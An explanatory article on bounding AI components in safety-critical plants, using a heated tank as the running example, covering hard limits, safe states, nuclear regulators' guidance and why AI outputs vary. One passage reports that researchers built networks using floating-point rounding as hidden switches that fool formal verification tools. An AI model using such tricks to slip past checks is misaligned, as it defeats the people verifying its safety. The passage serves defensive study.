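# Hard limits and operating envelopes for AI systems whose behaviour cannot be shown to repeat

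## What does it mean to bound an AI system instead of showing that it repeats?

Bounding an AI system means using equipment outside it to restrict what it can do, so that the case for safety does not rest on how the AI system behaves. Engineers do this when they cannot show that a system is repeatable, meaning that it gives the same output each time it gets the same input under the same conditions. The approach is older than AI. A pressure cooker has a valve that opens at a set pressure, whatever the cook does with the hob. A nuclear reactor has a protection system that acts automatically when a measurement passes a defined limit, regardless of what the control room is doing. AI is a new use for the approach because, for many AI components, nobody can fully specify the behaviour in advance.

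For example, an AI system might control an electric heater in a tank of liquid. It reads the instruments and sets the heater anywhere from off to full power, to keep the liquid at a useful temperature without wasting electricity. The tank must never exceed 200 °C. At some temperature below that, a thermometer triggers a relay (an electrically operated switch), separate from the AI system, that cuts power to the heater.

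In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. In this tank, the hazard is liquid hotter than 200 °C. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so the same overheated tank carries more risk beside a canteen than in an empty yard. A safe state is a condition that operators can put the plant in, and leave it in, without causing harm. For the tank, this means the heater is off and the liquid is cooling. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear sites need one. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), states that a safety case must show that the operator has reduced risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

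### What repeatability gives an engineer

Suppose a conventional program, with no AI in it, controls the heater. An engineer tests it with a high temperature reading and it turns the heater down. Because the program repeats, the same reading will have the same effect in service next year. If the heater once comes on when it should not, the engineer can replay the recorded readings to reproduce the fault, correct the program, and replay them again to confirm the repair. After an accident, an investigator can run the logged inputs through the program to reconstruct what it did. Operators benefit too. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, points out that reactor operators can memorise a plant's logic circuits and readily notice when one misbehaves.

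Even if a system's behaviour repeats, each test covers only one input, and even a tank can produce more combinations of readings than anyone could try. Testers of conventional software therefore concentrate on boundary values, the points where behaviour should change, and rely on behaviour between them being predictable. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR by the London safety consultancy Adelard, explains that this approach fails for AI because an AI component's output is often an erratic function of its inputs, with defects far from where a tester would look. Passing tests at two neighbouring points is therefore little evidence of how the component will behave between them.

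Adelard takes AI components to be repeatable in the narrow sense, like any other software, and still concludes that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that safety systems typically need. Testing shows even less about an AI system whose outputs vary, whether through deliberate random sampling or through the arithmetic of parallel processors, because even an input that the engineer has tested may produce a different output next time.

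Repairs are also hard to verify. Retraining a model to remove one error changes its behaviour across all inputs, in ways that nobody can predict except in the simplest models, so the engineer should expect new errors elsewhere. Rerunning the failed case shows only that the model now handles that case.

Nuclear regulators do not accept even ordinary software on tests alone. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the common position of eleven regulators and technical bodies, calls for evidence about the product, the quality of the process that produced it, and the competence of the people involved. The task force holds that its positions still apply to AI, but evidence about process is weaker there. Good practice in software development relies largely on tracing each requirement to the part of the design that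 meets it. Adelard finds no such trail in a trained model, where the data determine the behaviour.

Another possible approach is to have the AI system produce explanations for its outputs. Participants in an international exercise on AI that monitors plant data for anomalies judged explanations essential but insufficient for uses with high safety implications, according to the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency's summary, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. If a safety case requires such a number, it has to come from some other part of the plant.

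### The substitute argument

CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that if conventional systems control the limits on an AI component's inputs and outputs, trust may rest on "the wider system architecture rather than the AI component itself". For this to work, according to Adelard, the system as a whole must be safe for every possible output of the AI component, including the wrong ones. For the tank, the argument runs as follows.

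1. **List every output the AI system can produce.** For the tank this is one number, the heater setting. The list has to include anything that people act on, as well as signals to machinery. If the same AI system also writes maintenance notes, and a technician adjusts the relay on the strength of them, then the notes belong on the list. Adelard gives a similar warning about AI that only produces logs and diagnostics: it has no power to shut anything down, but an operator reads what it writes.

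2. **Limit that set from outside.** Some outputs come with a bound already, such as a component that can emit only 16-bit integers and so has a fixed range of values. Otherwise conventional software or hardware can cap the output, or a physical constraint can do it, such as a valve that cannot open beyond a certain flow rate.

3. **Show that everything left is safe.** This has to hold for combinations as well as for single values. AI that tunes several control parameters within fixed ranges qualifies only if every combination within those ranges is safe. Time matters too. Full power for a short while does a cool tank no harm, while full power for long enough may take it past 200 °C. Each heater setting can be harmless and a sequence of them dangerous.

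4. **Stop the system when that cannot be kept true.** If the temperature climbs towards 200 °C, the relay cuts the heater and the tank cools.

If the heater is too weak ever to bring the tank to 200 °C, the argument is complete at step three and doesn't need the fourth step. Nothing needs to check whether the AI system's settings are correct, and the plant carries on whatever they are. Adelard classes this as tolerating the failure of the AI. If the heater is powerful enough to reach that temperature, the AI system could cause a hazard, and the case depends on another component, the relay, to prevent it when the temperature rises.

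That is usually a good exchange, because an engineer can heat the thermometer, watch the relay open, and do it again tomorrow. Repeatability still matters, but only a simple part of the system has to show it. CNSC, ONR and NRC make the same case from general engineering principles. Engineers can analyse how simple technology fails, so putting the simplest possible technology alongside the AI may be an effective way to keep the AI's unknown failures from causing harm.

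The argument is limited mainly by its first step, which is to list what the system can do. Heater settings are easy to list, but when an AI system plans long sequences of actions across several connected machines, Adelard thinks that identifying every sequence is unlikely to be possible. An external constraint can sometimes make the argument work, as when an autonomous robot operates in an enclosed space, but only if the robot also lacks the means to cause a hazard inside that space, such as access to a tank of acid.

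Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, is cautiously favourable. Its summary of research it commissioned reports that operators can deploy AI successfully in a wide range of nuclear applications if they combine it with non-AI technologies. The research found no suitable way to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences, but ONR now sees indications that suitable architecture may make an adequate demonstration possible in some applications. ONR does not say which applications, and this is not a formal regulatory position.

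### Four kinds of restriction

Engineers use several words for the restrictions in this argument, and the differences affect what can go wrong.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | On the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability bound | A limit made by removing the means to act | Children's scissors with blunt ends | A heater too weak to bring the liquid to 200 °C |
| Hard limit | A bound on an output or state that the AI system cannot override, because something outside it enforces the bound | A speed limiter on a lorry, which holds the speed down however hard the driver presses the pedal | A separate circuit that caps the heater's power, whatever the AI system's setting |
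| Hard stop | An automatic action that removes the AI system's control and moves the plant or machine to a safe state | The safety clip on a treadmill, which halts the belt when the runner falls | The relay cutting the heater |
| Operating envelope | The stated set of conditions, states and actions within which the AI system may work | The label on a ladder that gives its maximum load and the ground it needs | A written range of temperatures and liquid levels |

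The great advantage of a capability bound is that nothing has to operate at the critical moment. Blunt scissors, for example, need no sensor to detect a finger. But the bound is permanent, so a weak heater is still weak on cold mornings, when the plant could use a strong one. A hard limit can allow the AI system to do more, but it relies on a device that has to work. The AI system stays in control within the limit, just as the lorry driver keeps driving at the capped speed. After a hard stop, the AI system controls nothing, and the plant has to be able to do without it. That is easy for a tank, which cools by itself, and much harder for an aircraft in flight.

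Unlike the other bounds, an operating envelope is a statement, so it restrains an AI system only when something detects that the system is near the edge and something else acts on it. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion study for ONR, calls these two parts monitors and guards. It gives, as one example of AI that a wider system can acceptably bound, a component with limited control over outputs, where hard limits constrain the behaviour and conventional monitors detect most failures.

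Adelard places the envelope where two regions overlap. The safe region comes from the safety requirements and hazard analysis, and the effective region is where specifications and tests indicate that the AI system performs well. For the tank, a cold liquid is inside the safe region, but an AI system trained only on data from a warm tank may perform badly there.

### What bounding leaves unproved

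The substitute argument does not show that the AI system is correct or useful. Adelard points out that if bounds keep the temperature from going too high, they would do the same for a component with no AI in it, "or even a random number generator". A random number generator controlling the tank would switch the heater arbitrarily between off and full power and would never keep the liquid at the temperature anyone wants, but the same limits would keep the tank as safe as before.

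According to Adelard, showing that every output of a bounded AI system is safe helps to establish that the risk is tolerable. To meet the ALARP test, the operator must also show that the system is preferable to the conventional alternatives. For the tank, the obvious alternative is a thermostat. If a thermostat holds the temperature just as well, it is hard to justify the AI system and any new faults it brings. ONR also expects this comparison, but concedes that there is often little real-world data to base it on.

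The random number generator is exactly as safe as the AI system only if the limits cannot fail. That is close to true with the weak heater, but the powerful heater depends on a relay that can stick. A random number generator would probably drive the tank up to the relay's trigger point more often than a competent AI system would, giving the relay more chances to fail. CNSC, ONR and NRC describe the same effect on a larger scale. An AI system that recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine does not directly affect the reactor's safety systems. But if the advice is poor, the turbine may trip more often, which trips the reactor too, and the protection systems then have to act more often than their designers intended. Poor performance can therefore reduce safety despite the limits, which is one reason to test the AI system even when the safety case does not rest on the results.

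Tightening the limits helps with safety but makes the system less useful. According to Adelard, a system with narrower outputs is much easier to monitor but gives up some of the benefits that were the reason for using AI. In the extreme case, an envelope that allows only one heater setting leaves the AI system nothing to decide. Less usefulness is lost where a conventional check can judge each output before anyone uses it. AI that proposes designs for a component can be wrong most of the time and still be worth having, provided that engineers can reliably pick out the one good design from the failures.

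## Why might an AI system give different outputs for the same input?

A trained neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with the input, mostly by multiplying and adding. In theory, the same input must give the same output. Specialists disagree about whether that holds in practice. Adelard told ONR in 2026 that an AI component that receives the same input again will repeat its earlier output. The safety engineers Wiggins and Hume, in *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, list the opposite among the hazards of AI: "The Output will not be the same for the same input".

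Both can be right, because "the same output" has at least four meanings. For the heated tank, they are:

- Identical bits: the AI system calculates exactly the same heater setting, down to the last digit.
- The same decision: the digits may differ slightly, but the heater does the same thing.
- The same behaviour in a loop with the physical world: the liquid warms and cools along the same path each time, even though every heater setting affects the next thermometer reading.
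- The same behaviour after an update: a new version of the model, or of the software that runs it, treats old readings as the old version did.

Engineers often need only that a system make the same decision every time, which it can do even when its outputs are not bit-for-bit identical. Even a system that gives bit-identical outputs for identical inputs can behave differently from one day to the next, because the readings from a real tank never repeat exactly.

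### Deliberate randomness

Some AI systems use random numbers by design. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely one.

Robot controllers can also give different outputs for the same input. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, tested GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The model turns random noise into arm movements, so the robot may grasp an object in one run and miss it in the next, even with the same instruction and the same objects in the same places.

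Engineers can remove this kind of variation by fixing the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers. The same seed gives the same numbers. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the random draws, and the arithmetic that leads up to them can also vary.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 64-bit format keeps about 16. Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total:

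- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3. Binary cannot represent 0.1 or 0.2 exactly, and the first addition gives 0.30000000000000004. Adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001.
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The small errors in 0.2 and 0.3 happen to cancel, so the first addition gives exactly 0.5. Adding 0.1 gives 0.6.

Suppose the tank's AI system adds these three numbers and switches the heater off if the total is more than 0.6. If it adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, the heater goes off, but if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first, the heater stays on. For most readings, the total would be too far from 0.6 for the order to matter. But some controllers, such as thermostats, spend much of their time close to a switching point.

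The error is not always tiny. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The company also added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A network adds thousands of products to calculate a single value, and AI hardware often stores them in shorter formats. One of the most common, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

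The order in which a GPU adds numbers can change an AI system's decision, even when the input is the same and nothing is drawn at random. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) reports that changing this order alone could make classifiers misclassify an unchanged input, particularly one close to the boundary between two classes. Standard tests that ignored the effect overestimated the classifiers' robustness by up to 4.6%.

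### Why the order changes

AI systems mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum into parts, work on the parts at the same time and then combine them. Thinking Machines Lab showed that language models' outputs usually don't vary because the GPU adds the parts in the unpredictable order they finish, though this is a popular explanation. The standard software combines the parts in a set order, and when the company ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical.

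Outputs can differ for the same input because a server processes requests from several users together, in a batch, to use a GPU efficiently. The software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the order of addition, and therefore the result, can depend on how busy the server is. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user controls only one of those requests and can't see why the answers vary.

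Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company replaced the relevant software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

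A language model uses its own earlier tokens to produce the next one, so a single changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through the model Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then ran them again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

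The popular explanation, that the GPU adds numbers in a different order from run to run, holds for some software. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) reports tests of LoRA adapters, small add-ons that specialise a language model for a task, with each workload run ten times. When the GPU added partial results as they arrived, 37% to 40% of outputs changed between runs, even at a fixed batch size. Adding them in a set order made every repeat identical at a given batch size, but about 39% of outputs still changed when the batch size changed. An engineer who fixes only the order of addition can therefore see repeat tests pass in the laboratory at one batch size, then get different outputs in service when the batch size changes.

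Other users' requests can affect the output more directly in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. *DiFR* (2025) notes that these parts have limited capacity, so which part handles one user's token can depend on what other people are asking at that moment.

Image models show the same pattern. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six image generators on three types of GPU with the prompt and seed fixed. Exact replays always gave identical images, but placing the request in a batch changed nearly every image. Batching changed all 100 images from one model, Emu3.5, and their average structural similarity to the originals was about 0.6, where 1 means identical. For another model, HiDream-O1, batching had no effect in two number formats but changed the images substantially in a third, so an engineer cannot assume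 that a result for one configuration applies to another.

Different hardware also changes the arithmetic. GPU generations differ in how they round and how they combine multiplication with addition. Compilers and maths libraries rearrange calculations to make them faster, and *TOPLOC* (2025) lists these rearrangements, along with the version of Nvidia's CUDA software, among the causes of differing results. When Conde and colleagues ran one model on two types of GPU, no image matched exactly, and the differences were as large as those from batching.

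### When different bits lead to different decisions

Many of these differences are harmless. Feynman was born in Queens, which is in New York City, so both answers are correct. Conde and colleagues judged most of the changed images to be as good as the originals, but some pictures of digits and counters were visibly worse. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore advises developers to decide whether they need identical text or only stable performance on the task.

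Models can also give substantively different answers to the same input. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) reports an experiment in which four models had to find the faulty lines in computer programs, with 13 runs per program at temperature zero. The researchers compared only the lines each model picked, so differences in wording did not count. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs, the models gave more than one answer for 71% to 87% of the programs. DeepSeek-V3 averaged more than five different answers per program.

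Agents take many steps towards a goal, so they have more opportunities to diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) draws on 60,000 attempts by AI agents to solve software problems. One agent solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the same problems across ten identical evaluations. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation between evaluations, and increased it for some models. Results for individual problems must have varied at least as much, because these percentages are averages in which gains on some problems partly cancel losses on others.

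An AI system may finish one run and stop early on another, even with the same input. In *ARIA* (2026), a study of AI that tests car infotainment systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran six tests five times each, and 25 of the 30 runs agreed with the most common result for their test. Most of the disagreement came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. For a controller, stopping early is still a different output, and the plant needs a safe response to it.

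### Behaviour in a loop with the physical world

A controller's output changes the system it controls, and that system supplies the controller's next input. Valle and colleagues studied this feedback in a simulated rover that a neural network steers using camera images. How long the network takes to process an image depends on what else the computer is doing. If there is a slight delay, the rover moves a little further before the next picture, so the network receives a different image and steers differently. Message delays and the simulator's own physics add more variation. The same test can therefore end with the rover on the track in one run and off it in another, even though the network is unchanged.

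Such variation makes faults harder to investigate. A standard method is to remove parts of a failing test, rerunning it each time, until only the parts needed to trigger the failure remain. With repeatable software, one run is enough to judge each shortened test. Valle and colleagues ran each one 30 times, and when they tried 50 runs, shortening a single test could take more than 24 hours. But the shortened tests reproduced failures more reliably than the originals. On two of the three rover tracks, their faster method typically produced a test that triggered the failure every time.

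The simulator can also affect the test result. Valle and colleagues cite earlier research on autonomous driving in which, under some configurations, up to 74% of tests gave inconsistent results when repeated. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping network that failed on a road in two simulators but passed on it in a third. When a test result changes, an engineer has to find out whether the AI system or the test equipment caused the change.

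Outside a simulator, sensors add noise. The tank's thermometer reading may vary by a fraction of a degree while the liquid's temperature is steady, so the AI system receives slightly different inputs. The effect of this noise depends on whether the control loop corrects the resulting errors. If a low reading makes the AI system heat the tank a little too much, the next reading will be higher and a sensible controller will reduce the power, so the error shrinks. A rover that has left its track may have no such correction, because its camera no longer shows the lines it follows.

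### Changes over time

An AI system that keeps learning in service can answer the same question differently later because its weights have changed. According to Adelard, a safety case for such a system would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which is unlikely to be feasible in most cases. Adelard therefore assumes, unless it states otherwise, that training has finished before the system goes into use.

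Wiggins and Hume describe an AI system that learns the normal flow, pressure and temperature of a pipeline and adjusts as these change. As it learns, it may push the pipeline towards its limits more or less often, which changes how often the protection system has to act. Any calculation based on the original rate then goes out of date. For the tank, an estimate of how often the relay has to act would apply only to the version of the AI system that the engineer measured.

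A company that uses a model over the internet can't rely on its weights staying fixed, because the supplier may replace the model while keeping the same name and address. The supplier may also keep the model but install a new maths library or move the service to different GPUs, which can change the order of addition and therefore the output. Unless the supplier announces the change, the user can detect it only from the outputs, and may mistake a new version for ordinary variation.

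Retraining a model on the same data does not reliably recover its old behaviour. Conde and colleagues cite research by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit in a network's starting weights led to a very different network after training. An operator who may need the old version therefore has to keep a copy of its trained weights as well as the training recipe.

### What engineers can make repeatable today

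Adelard's statement is true under conditions an engineer can arrange. The weights must be frozen, and any random draws must use a recorded seed. The chip and software must stay the same, and the order of addition must not depend on timing or on other requests. If the system remembers earlier readings, its memory counts as part of the input. A small network that controls the tank from its own processor, taking one set of readings at a time, can meet all these conditions, and no other user's request can change its batch size. Conde and colleagues found that even large image models gave identical results whenever they processed the same request alone on the same equipment.

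A typical language model on a shared server can give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero. This matters for the use Adelard has in mind, in which AI checks operators' decisions and raises an alert when its answer differs from theirs. Adelard expects consistency to be an advantage in monotonous tasks, where people make mistakes. But if the checker ran on a shared server, the same plant data could produce an alert when the server was quiet and none when it was busy.

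Shared servers can give repeatable outputs too, but they run more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The ordinary software took 26 seconds. The repeatable version took 55 seconds at first, and 42 after the company improved one component. Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown when only one user needs repeatability. Their server produced 931 tokens a second with 11 ordinary requests, but only about 415 when one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic.

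Newer methods make outputs repeatable with less slowdown. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens quickly in the usual way, then recalculate them in blocks of fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. If a token doesn't match, the server returns to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of requests never need this correction, and requests that don't require repeatability skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that pads batches to fixed sizes so that the order of addition never changes. The system processed between 15% and 324% more than software that makes every calculation independent of batch size.

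Repeatability across different chips is harder. *EigenAI* (2026) concludes that a repeatable service has to use a single GPU architecture. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports progress on matrix multiplication, the largest part of the computation. On every GPU tested, Nvidia's standard library gave different results at 11 of 12 batch sizes than it gave for a single request. The researchers' replacement gave identical bits at every batch size and on all three types of GPU. At a typical batch size, it was only a few percent slower than software tuned separately for each size, but it was up to 25% slower for small batches.

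Another option is to avoid floating-point arithmetic. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order if the total fits in the space available, and fixed-point arithmetic uses whole numbers to represent fractions. This suits small controllers. But storing a network's weights as whole numbers is not enough if the GPU converts them back to floating-point numbers to do the sums. Conde and colleagues tested several image models that stored their weights this way, and most of them still gave different images in a batch.

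To reproduce an output exactly, an investigator also needs a record of the conditions under which the system ran. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends logging the model and software versions, the number format, the contents of any cache (stored results from earlier calculations) and the rules for forming batches. An operator who logs only the input and output may be unable to reproduce a fault after an accident, even on the original equipment.

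### Repeatable but unsafe

Suppose the tank's network correctly turns the heater off at one high reading, but turns it to full power when the reading is a tenth of a degree higher. If the network is perfectly repeatable, it will make this mistake every time it gets the higher reading. An engineer who tests the lower reading 1,000 times will see 1,000 correct results and learn nothing about the higher one. In service, sensor noise could change the reading from the lower value to the higher one within seconds.

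The engineer needs to know whether the network is robust, meaning that its decision stays the same for all inputs close to a given one. Some software tools can prove this for certain networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) sets out the usual form of the proof. It starts with an input *x*\* and a distance ε, which for the tank could be the largest error expected from the thermometer. It also uses a function *f* that is zero or more whenever the network makes the right decision. The tool must prove that *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every input *x* within ε of *x*\*.

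The function *f* describes an ideal network with exact arithmetic, but the plant runs a version that rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. If the order of addition can vary, the real network has a set of possible outputs for each input, and a valid proof must show that all of them are safe. Szász and colleagues built networks that used rounding differences as hidden switches, so that they behaved well in theory but wrongly on particular equipment. Every proof tool they tested failed to detect the problem.

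These deliberate acts of sabotage show that a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the one running in the plant. They are not evidence that ordinary networks often behave this way. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, because it puts a known limit on the rounding error, which a proof can allow for. Even then, the proof would cover only inputs within ε of the readings the engineer chose to check.

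## How does risk assessment decide whether limits are enough?

Risk assessment for a conventional plant usually starts with how often each part fails. An engineer finds the failure rate of a pump, works out what happens when the pump stops, and adds protection until the resulting accident is rare enough. The first step is difficult for an AI component, because nobody can say with much confidence how often it will be wrong. The engineer must therefore decide how much protection the equipment around it has to provide.

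### Can anyone give an AI component a failure rate?

CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify an AI component's probability of failure, and concluded that it is difficult to trust such a component to perform a function "with any level of integrity". Integrity here means how far engineers can rely on a device to perform its safety function when needed.

British experts had reached the same view a year earlier, in a pilot exercise involving ONR, the Environment Agency (England's environmental regulator) and nuclear operators. According to *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, the two regulators' 2023 report on the exercise, participants did not think anyone could put a reliability figure on an AI component, and felt that trying to do so "could drive the wrong behaviours". Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level,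 the standard grade for protective equipment, had failed.

The position had changed little by March 2026, when Adelard told ONR that an AI component could not currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software. The three regulators said that nobody could calculate the figure, while Adelard says that nobody could show it to be good enough, except perhaps in the simplest applications. The two claims have much the same effect on a safety case.

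The obvious ways to estimate an AI system's reliability all have problems. An engineer could run the system on thousands of recorded readings and count the errors, but the result would apply only to similar readings. Plant faults and failed sensors are rare in such records, and safety often depends most on the AI system when they occur. Many AI models also produce a confidence score with each output. Adelard warns engineers not to treat this score as a probability or use it in reliability calculations, because there is little evidence of how it relates to the chance that the output is correct.

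A flaw in an AI component causes an error whenever a triggering input arrives, so the errors are not strictly random. But because nobody can list the triggering inputs, Adelard considers it more practical to treat the errors as if they were random. An engineer can then assume an error rate and check how much the risk assessment depends on it.

ONR and the Environment Agency more cautiously advise users to set the probability of an AI failure to 1 where the failure could have significant consequences, so that the assessment does not rely on the AI component behaving well. They consider this reasonable until there is a way to measure the uncertainty. This advice is a finding from the pilot, not formal policy.

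### Sorting systems by what a failure could do

Without a failure rate, an assessor can still ask how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could step in. CNSC, ONR and NRC combine these two questions in a chart with four regions.

| | AI helps people to decide | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three, such as AI that helps to design or maintain safety systems | Region four, such as AI that optimises control and protection |
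| **Failure has little or no direct effect** | Region one, where operators may have the most freedom to use AI | Region two, where people have less time to correct a fault |

Regions three and four differ in whether there is time to check the AI system's output before acting on it. In region three there is, and the check has to be thorough because a missed error could significantly affect safety, possibly at every reactor that uses the same AI system. In region four, a check may be technically possible but take too long, so either the AI system has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to cope when it doesn't.

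The heated tank is in the right-hand column because the AI system sets the heater without waiting for approval. If hot liquid could injure people nearby, the tank belongs in region four. ONR was still using the chart in 2026, when it said it aimed to move gradually from the bottom left corner towards the centre.

The three regulators do not claim that the chart can quantify risk. Adelard's route map adds detail to both axes. It rates the risk from autonomy as low for AI that informs or advises people, medium for AI with limited control, such as the tank's, and high for fully autonomous AI. These ratings are relative, since even advice can be very risky if it misleads operators during a critical decision.

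For the other axis, Adelard asks how easily anyone could detect a failure, as well as how much it would matter:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable failures** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Undetectable failures** | Low | Medium | High |

A detectable failure is one that conventional monitors can easily catch or that is obvious to anyone watching. If the AI system overheats the tank, for example, an ordinary thermometer shows it. An undetectable failure is typically an output that is plausible but wrong, and it probably goes unnoticed until it starts to affect other parts of the plant. If the AI system also estimated how far the tank's wall had corroded, a bad estimate could look reasonable until the wall leaked.

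An operator who places an AI system in the "no impact" column still has to show, with evidence, why the system could not interfere with safety functions.

Adelard left the frequency of failure out of this table because it may be hard to determine. Its example is failure on inputs unlike the training data. The likelihood of such failures is very difficult to estimate and may change whenever someone retrains the model. But risk depends on likelihood as well as severity, and the table gives the same rating to an AI system that fails every hour as to one that fails every ten years. An assessor can use the table to judge how much trust a system needs, but not to decide whether a particular set of limits provides that much.

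### What makes a system "acceptably bounded"?

Adelard proposes that the nuclear industry start with simple, less critical uses of AI and work towards harder ones. The route map describes four stages:

1. **Minimal safety risk.** AI predicts when parts will need maintenance, for example, or draws operators' attention to important alarms.
2. **A safety-related risk that the wider system can acceptably bound.** Conventional monitors and guards can watch the AI thoroughly and step in.
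3. **A safety-related risk that is difficult to bound.** Nobody can fully monitor whether the AI is behaving correctly, but the consequences of failure are low enough to tolerate, perhaps because the plant has a safe state. A simpler AI model, such as a decision tree, might have a veto over the main one.
4. **A safety-critical risk under tight constraints.** A failure would significantly affect safety, so the operator has to justify the AI by the risks it removes. The constraints might include a ban on full autonomy without effective human supervision, or a preference for models that people can understand, even if they perform less well.

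These grades are provisional, because what is hard to assure today may become easier. Adelard thinks the industry is still near the beginning, and expects regulators to accept the first AI components within about one to five years, in uses that demand little reliability.

Hard limits matter most in the second stage. Adelard intends this stage for AI that works in a fairly closed, predictable setting or has simple outputs. Confidence that the monitors and guards will work must be high, and the safety case can require only modest reliability from the AI itself. The tank fits this description well because the AI system controls one heater and the hazard is a high temperature, which a thermometer can detect.

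Another of Adelard's examples is AI that shuts a plant down when it detects trouble, with a conventional shutdown system or an operator as backup. If the AI misses a real problem, the backup acts. If it shuts the plant down for no reason, the plant loses production, so the AI still has to be reasonably good to be worth using.

"Acceptably" has no numerical definition. Adelard lists how much monitors and guards can reduce risk as a question for future research. But for simple equipment like the tank's, engineers can already calculate this with ordinary reliability methods.

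### Three claims a safety case can make

Adelard identifies three claims that can support the use of AI despite its failures. The operator can claim that the plant tolerates the failures, as with the tank's weak heater, or that something else catches them, as the relay does with the powerful heater. The operator can also accept that the AI might cause a hazard but claim that it prevents or reduces more significant risks. For example, if a worker would otherwise have to stand beside the hot tank and adjust the heater by hand, the AI might make the job safer overall even if it occasionally overheated the tank. One safety case can use different claims for different hazards.

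The 2023 pilot shows how the choice of claim can change a design. One of its two scenarios was a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which technicians handle radioactive material through gloves fixed in the wall. AI-controlled robotic arms could spare the technicians the radiation, but an arm might break the cabinet. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest an argument from benefit, that the risk of such damage may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose. Participants in the pilot preferred to change the equipment. ONR and Environment Agency report that, for a robot working autonomously, the key step was to replace the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm could plausibly exert in a fault. Another option was to make the arm weaker. Either change would let the plant tolerate AI mistakes that could otherwise break the container.

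The argument from benefit is usually the hardest to make, because weighing the AI's risks against its benefits requires its failure rate, which nobody can supply. In the pilot's other scenario, AI would help to find defects in plant structures. The operator could put human inspectors' probability of detecting a defect at about 90%, but had no defensible figure for the AI.

Adelard's advice on automating a human task reflects this difficulty. If an AI failure, or recovering from it, would be far more dangerous than the original task, the AI would probably have to be more trustworthy than anyone could demonstrate. The argument for using AI may succeed if the consequences of failure are negligible and recovery is no more dangerous than doing the task without AI, because the failure rate then hardly matters.

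### In what order should an engineer consider the options?

Taken together, the advice from Adelard and the regulators suggests trying simpler technology first, then making the AI repeatable, then limiting it, and deciding against AI if none of these is enough.

CNSC, ONR and NRC prefer simple technology and warn that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system. Adelard adds that if an engineer can write a rule that gives the right decision for any input, conventional software or hardware is likely to be the better choice. For the tank, the AI system has to offer something that a thermostat cannot, such as saving more electricity than any simple rule could.

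If it does, making the AI system repeatable is worthwhile where this is easy, as it is for a small network on its own processor. The pilot's participants recommended locking AI algorithms down and controlling any modifications. They saw a possible use for systems that keep learning in service, but only as aids with no safety role. A repeatable network can still be unsafe, so it also needs limits if its mistakes could hurt someone.

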